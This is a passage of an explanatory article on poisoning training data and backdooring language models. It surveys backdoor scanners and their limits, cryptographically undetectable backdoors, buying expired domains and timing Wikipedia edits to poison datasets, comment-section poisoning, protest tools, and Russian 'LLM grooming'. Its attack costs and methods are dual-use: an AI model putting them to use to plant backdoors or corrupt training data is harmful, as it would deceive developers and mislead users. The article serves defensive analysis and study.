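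Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that checks whether a downloaded model has a backdoor. It is based on the finding that backdoored models tend to reproduce pieces of their poisoned training data. The scanner prompts the model to produce memorized text, picks out suspicious phrases, and checks whether a phrase draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable.

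The phrase doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because partial or corrupted versions often work too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even different words could activate the backdoors it tested.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

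*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that backdoored models leak their poisoning data. In its model, the trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series rather than a fixed phrase. Only 1 of 512 sampled outputs related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The paper tested only unprompted sampling, not the whole scanner, but the result suggests that triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases.

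Another approach, tested in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), looks for traces of a backdoor in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. The original test falsely flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. The original false-alarm rate had been measured only on models trained in one way, so it was little evidence of the rate for models trained differently.

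Both methods need the model's weights. Someone who can only send prompts to a model might use the procedure in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), which feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt. Across six backdoored models, it found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. On clean models, it raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds, and repeating the prompt raised none in 1,200. In one of the six backdoored models, neither procedure found anything.

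Detecting a trigger does not necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while suppressing other features stopped it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners cannot find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

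One construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The attacker adds a check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the classifier's output if the signature is valid. The attacker has the secret key, so they can sign any input by altering it slightly. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input where its output differs from the original classifier's.

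Someone who inspects the model might notice the signature check, so a second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who sees the weights and the training data. It applies to methods that draw a layer of random features and then train on top of them. The attacker uses the prescribed data and algorithm but tampers with the random numbers, which still look random to anyone without the secret. The proof covers only specific methods of this kind, not every way of training a deep network.

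An attacker who only contributes data controls neither the random numbers nor the code, so they cannot use either construction. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a further reason why the limit does not carry over. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger, and suppose V enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on m examples produces a model that follows V, a defender with m labeled examples of their own can run the same training program and learn V too. If V is too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic rule with a secret key can be, the poisoning fails.

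Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers. A person who has just downloaded a model normally has none. The theorem also excludes attackers who use a secret to optimize the poisoned inputs, even though data contributors can choose their inputs. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a defender can find every backdoor planted through data.

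## Poisoning outside the laboratory

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves. An outsider first has to get them there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this could cost as little as $60.

### Buying part of a dataset

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and could infringe copyright. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the images from those addresses. If a listed site's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the old addresses. The buyer can't change the captions, but can look for domains whose images have captions that suit the attack.

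Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and how much those domains would cost to buy. The figures in the last column of the table are minimums.

| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share a buyer could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
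| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |

A buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. To test a smaller attack, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset. They chose images that had useful captions and were hosted on domains that cost $1,000 in total. A model they then trained to match images with text misclassified a target image in 60% of attempts. In a second attack, a safety filter wrongly flagged a target image as indecent more than 90% of the time.

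People were still downloading these lists. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, logged the requests without serving any images, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Wikipedia is open to a different attack. Developers train models on its official snapshots, which a program makes by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can usually estimate to within about half an hour when the program will copy an article, and edit the article just before. If the program copies the edit before a volunteer undoes it, the edit stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that about 6.5% of malicious edits timed this way would end up in the English snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They didn't make any edits to test this, and Wikipedia's bans and rate limits would hinder anyone who tried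 the attack on a large scale.

After the researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, six datasets adopted cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program. The check stops the expired-domain attack but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that moderators could correct it first. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

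Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. In the 2018 dataset, they found one domain with a new owner and different images, but it only served advertisements. More than 40% of the images in LAION-400M had changed, but they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. In 2023, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

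### Planting text in comment sections

An attacker can also post comments on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how many of these comments would reach a training set. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the edited pages through the filters of an open training dataset.

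Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the later filters kept 5.5% of the pages that still contained one. Multiplying the three shares gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. But most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 comments. The true number is probably higher, because moderators and spam filters would delete some comments.

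Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the study's tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted factual claims. Random tokens like those in Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment would therefore work poorly against such a developer.

The researchers also trained small models on text that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.001% of the training tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights favored the attacker's choice 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% without poison. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference shrank from 11.2 to 2.3 percentage points.

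### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data openly, to protect their work or to sabotage AI companies. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists make small, hard-to-see changes to their pictures before posting them. An image generator trained on these pictures learns false associations. Its developers claim that fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt a model's response to one prompt, so that a request for a dog might produce a cat. They showed this on models they had trained on the altered images. The effect on a commercial generator would also depend on whether the company collected the images and how it processed them.

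Futurism reported in January 2026 on the launch of Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect poisoned data. According to a source quoted by The Register, the project's members work for major US AI companies. The damage they hope for is still a prediction, which Futurism says could in theory come true if the project became large enough.

The protest movement grew during 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group, r/poison, that started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This changed the output of a deployed product, but a search summary draws on pages the system has just retrieved, so the false claim may not have come from training.

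SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form*, a repost of an article from The Conversation, compares poisoning to earlier sabotage by workers and says that 250 documents could compromise models of any size. But that result is for a backdoor, and many protesters want to make models worse in general. Halder and colleagues found that such damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, so protesters would have to poison more data as training sets grow.

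Companies also clean their data before training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialized models in hospitals or banks may be easier targets, because they are often trained on narrower datasets with fewer checks. Protesters who poison data could then harm patients or customers instead of the companies they oppose.

### The Pravda network

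The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, argued that the articles were meant more for AI systems than for human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*).

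Leaked documents from a different Russian operation show the same intention. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman summarizes Bloomberg's reporting that the documents describe monthly quotas for influencing AI systems and plans for reference websites built for AI developers to scrape. The documents are not evidence of what any model has learned.

Tests of how often chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network have produced very different results. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers and debunked them in 48.22%, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles (Gizmodo). *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The paper's own test, in April 2025,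 covered 416 answers from four chatbots, of which 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited Pravda.

Nearly all the citations in that test were in answers to very specific questions that hardly any reliable sources covered. The study therefore attributes them to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little except propaganda. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives the same explanation for a much higher figure. In its test, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers on contested topics. These percentages evidently depend heavily on the choice of questions, so none of them is a general error rate.

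A larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), found a different pattern in 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the whole explanation. Only 1% of the citations led to the Pravda network, and most of the rest led to openly Russian state media and institutions.

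### Learned or retrieved

These tests mainly concern chatbots that can search the web. Such a chatbot retrieves pages and bases its answer on their text, without changing the model's weights. If the operator blocks the Pravda sites, the chatbot can no longer use them, but a claim learned in training would remain in the weights. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" (Meduza (2025)).

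A tester can check whether a model retrieved a false claim or learned it in training by asking the same question with search turned off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from retrieval. A model also can't have learned a claim that first appeared after its training data ended. If the model still repeats the claim without search, the tester has to rule out other sources, because Pravda copies material that also appears elsewhere. A made-up name or number found only on Pravda pages would be better evidence that the model learned the claim from Pravda. The developer could go further by searching the training data for those pages and training a second model without them.

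DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closest to such a test. DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly release of about 2 billion items, they would make up only 0.002% of it. But in the small models trained on praise for one company, an even smaller share of poisoned tokens shifted answers on a narrow topic before fine-tuning.

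DFRLab then gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of various articles to see whether it would continue them word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether models learn from them. The model did reproduce most of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although nearly 10,000 of the campaign's pages had been archived. This doesn't prove that Meta had filtered those pages out, because models can't recite most of their training data.

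DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result is good evidence that propaganda reached the training set of a widely used model, but it doesn't show that the article changed the model's answers to ordinary questions. For Pravda, the evidence shows only that its pages are in an archive that developers may use for training.

### Why confirmed cases are rare

Tay is the best-known case of a deployed chatbot being corrupted. Microsoft shut it down in 2016, after 16 hours, because hostile users had led it to post offensive tweets (*Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025). Users could also make Tay repeat sentences on command, so some of the offensive tweets were not learned. Spam filters are a clearer example of attempted poisoning. In 2018, Elie Bursztein of Google reported at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts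 of spam as legitimate.

None of the cases in this section is a confirmed backdoor that an outsider planted in a production language model through its training data. This is only weak evidence that no such backdoors exist, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, and outsiders can't search a secret training set for poisoned documents. An odd answer doesn't prove poisoning either, since it could also come from retrieval, an accidental error in the data or hallucination.

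Large AI companies also rarely comment on poisoning, and nobody can prove how effective it is on a wide scale, according to Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, which summarizes an article from MakeUseOf. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but that doesn't reveal whether any succeeded. By contrast, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model whose developers removed sites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, from its training data. A count of removed pages would not show how much propaganda a filter missed.

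### Guidance and law

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published non-binding joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It covers both attacks described by Carlini and colleagues and recommends that organizations record where their data came from, use hashes to detect changes, and digitally sign trusted versions. These measures can show that a file has changed since someone approved it, but not that it was harmless when approved, so they offer little protection against a poisoned comment that was already on the page when the crawler first visited.

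Articles 10 and 15(5) of the EU's AI Act create legal duties only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Article 10 requires suitable data management, including attention to the data's origin, errors and possible biases. Article 15(5) names data poisoning and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to it. A general-purpose language model does not fall under these articles merely because it is large or widely used.

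Neither article's requirements for high-risk systems apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
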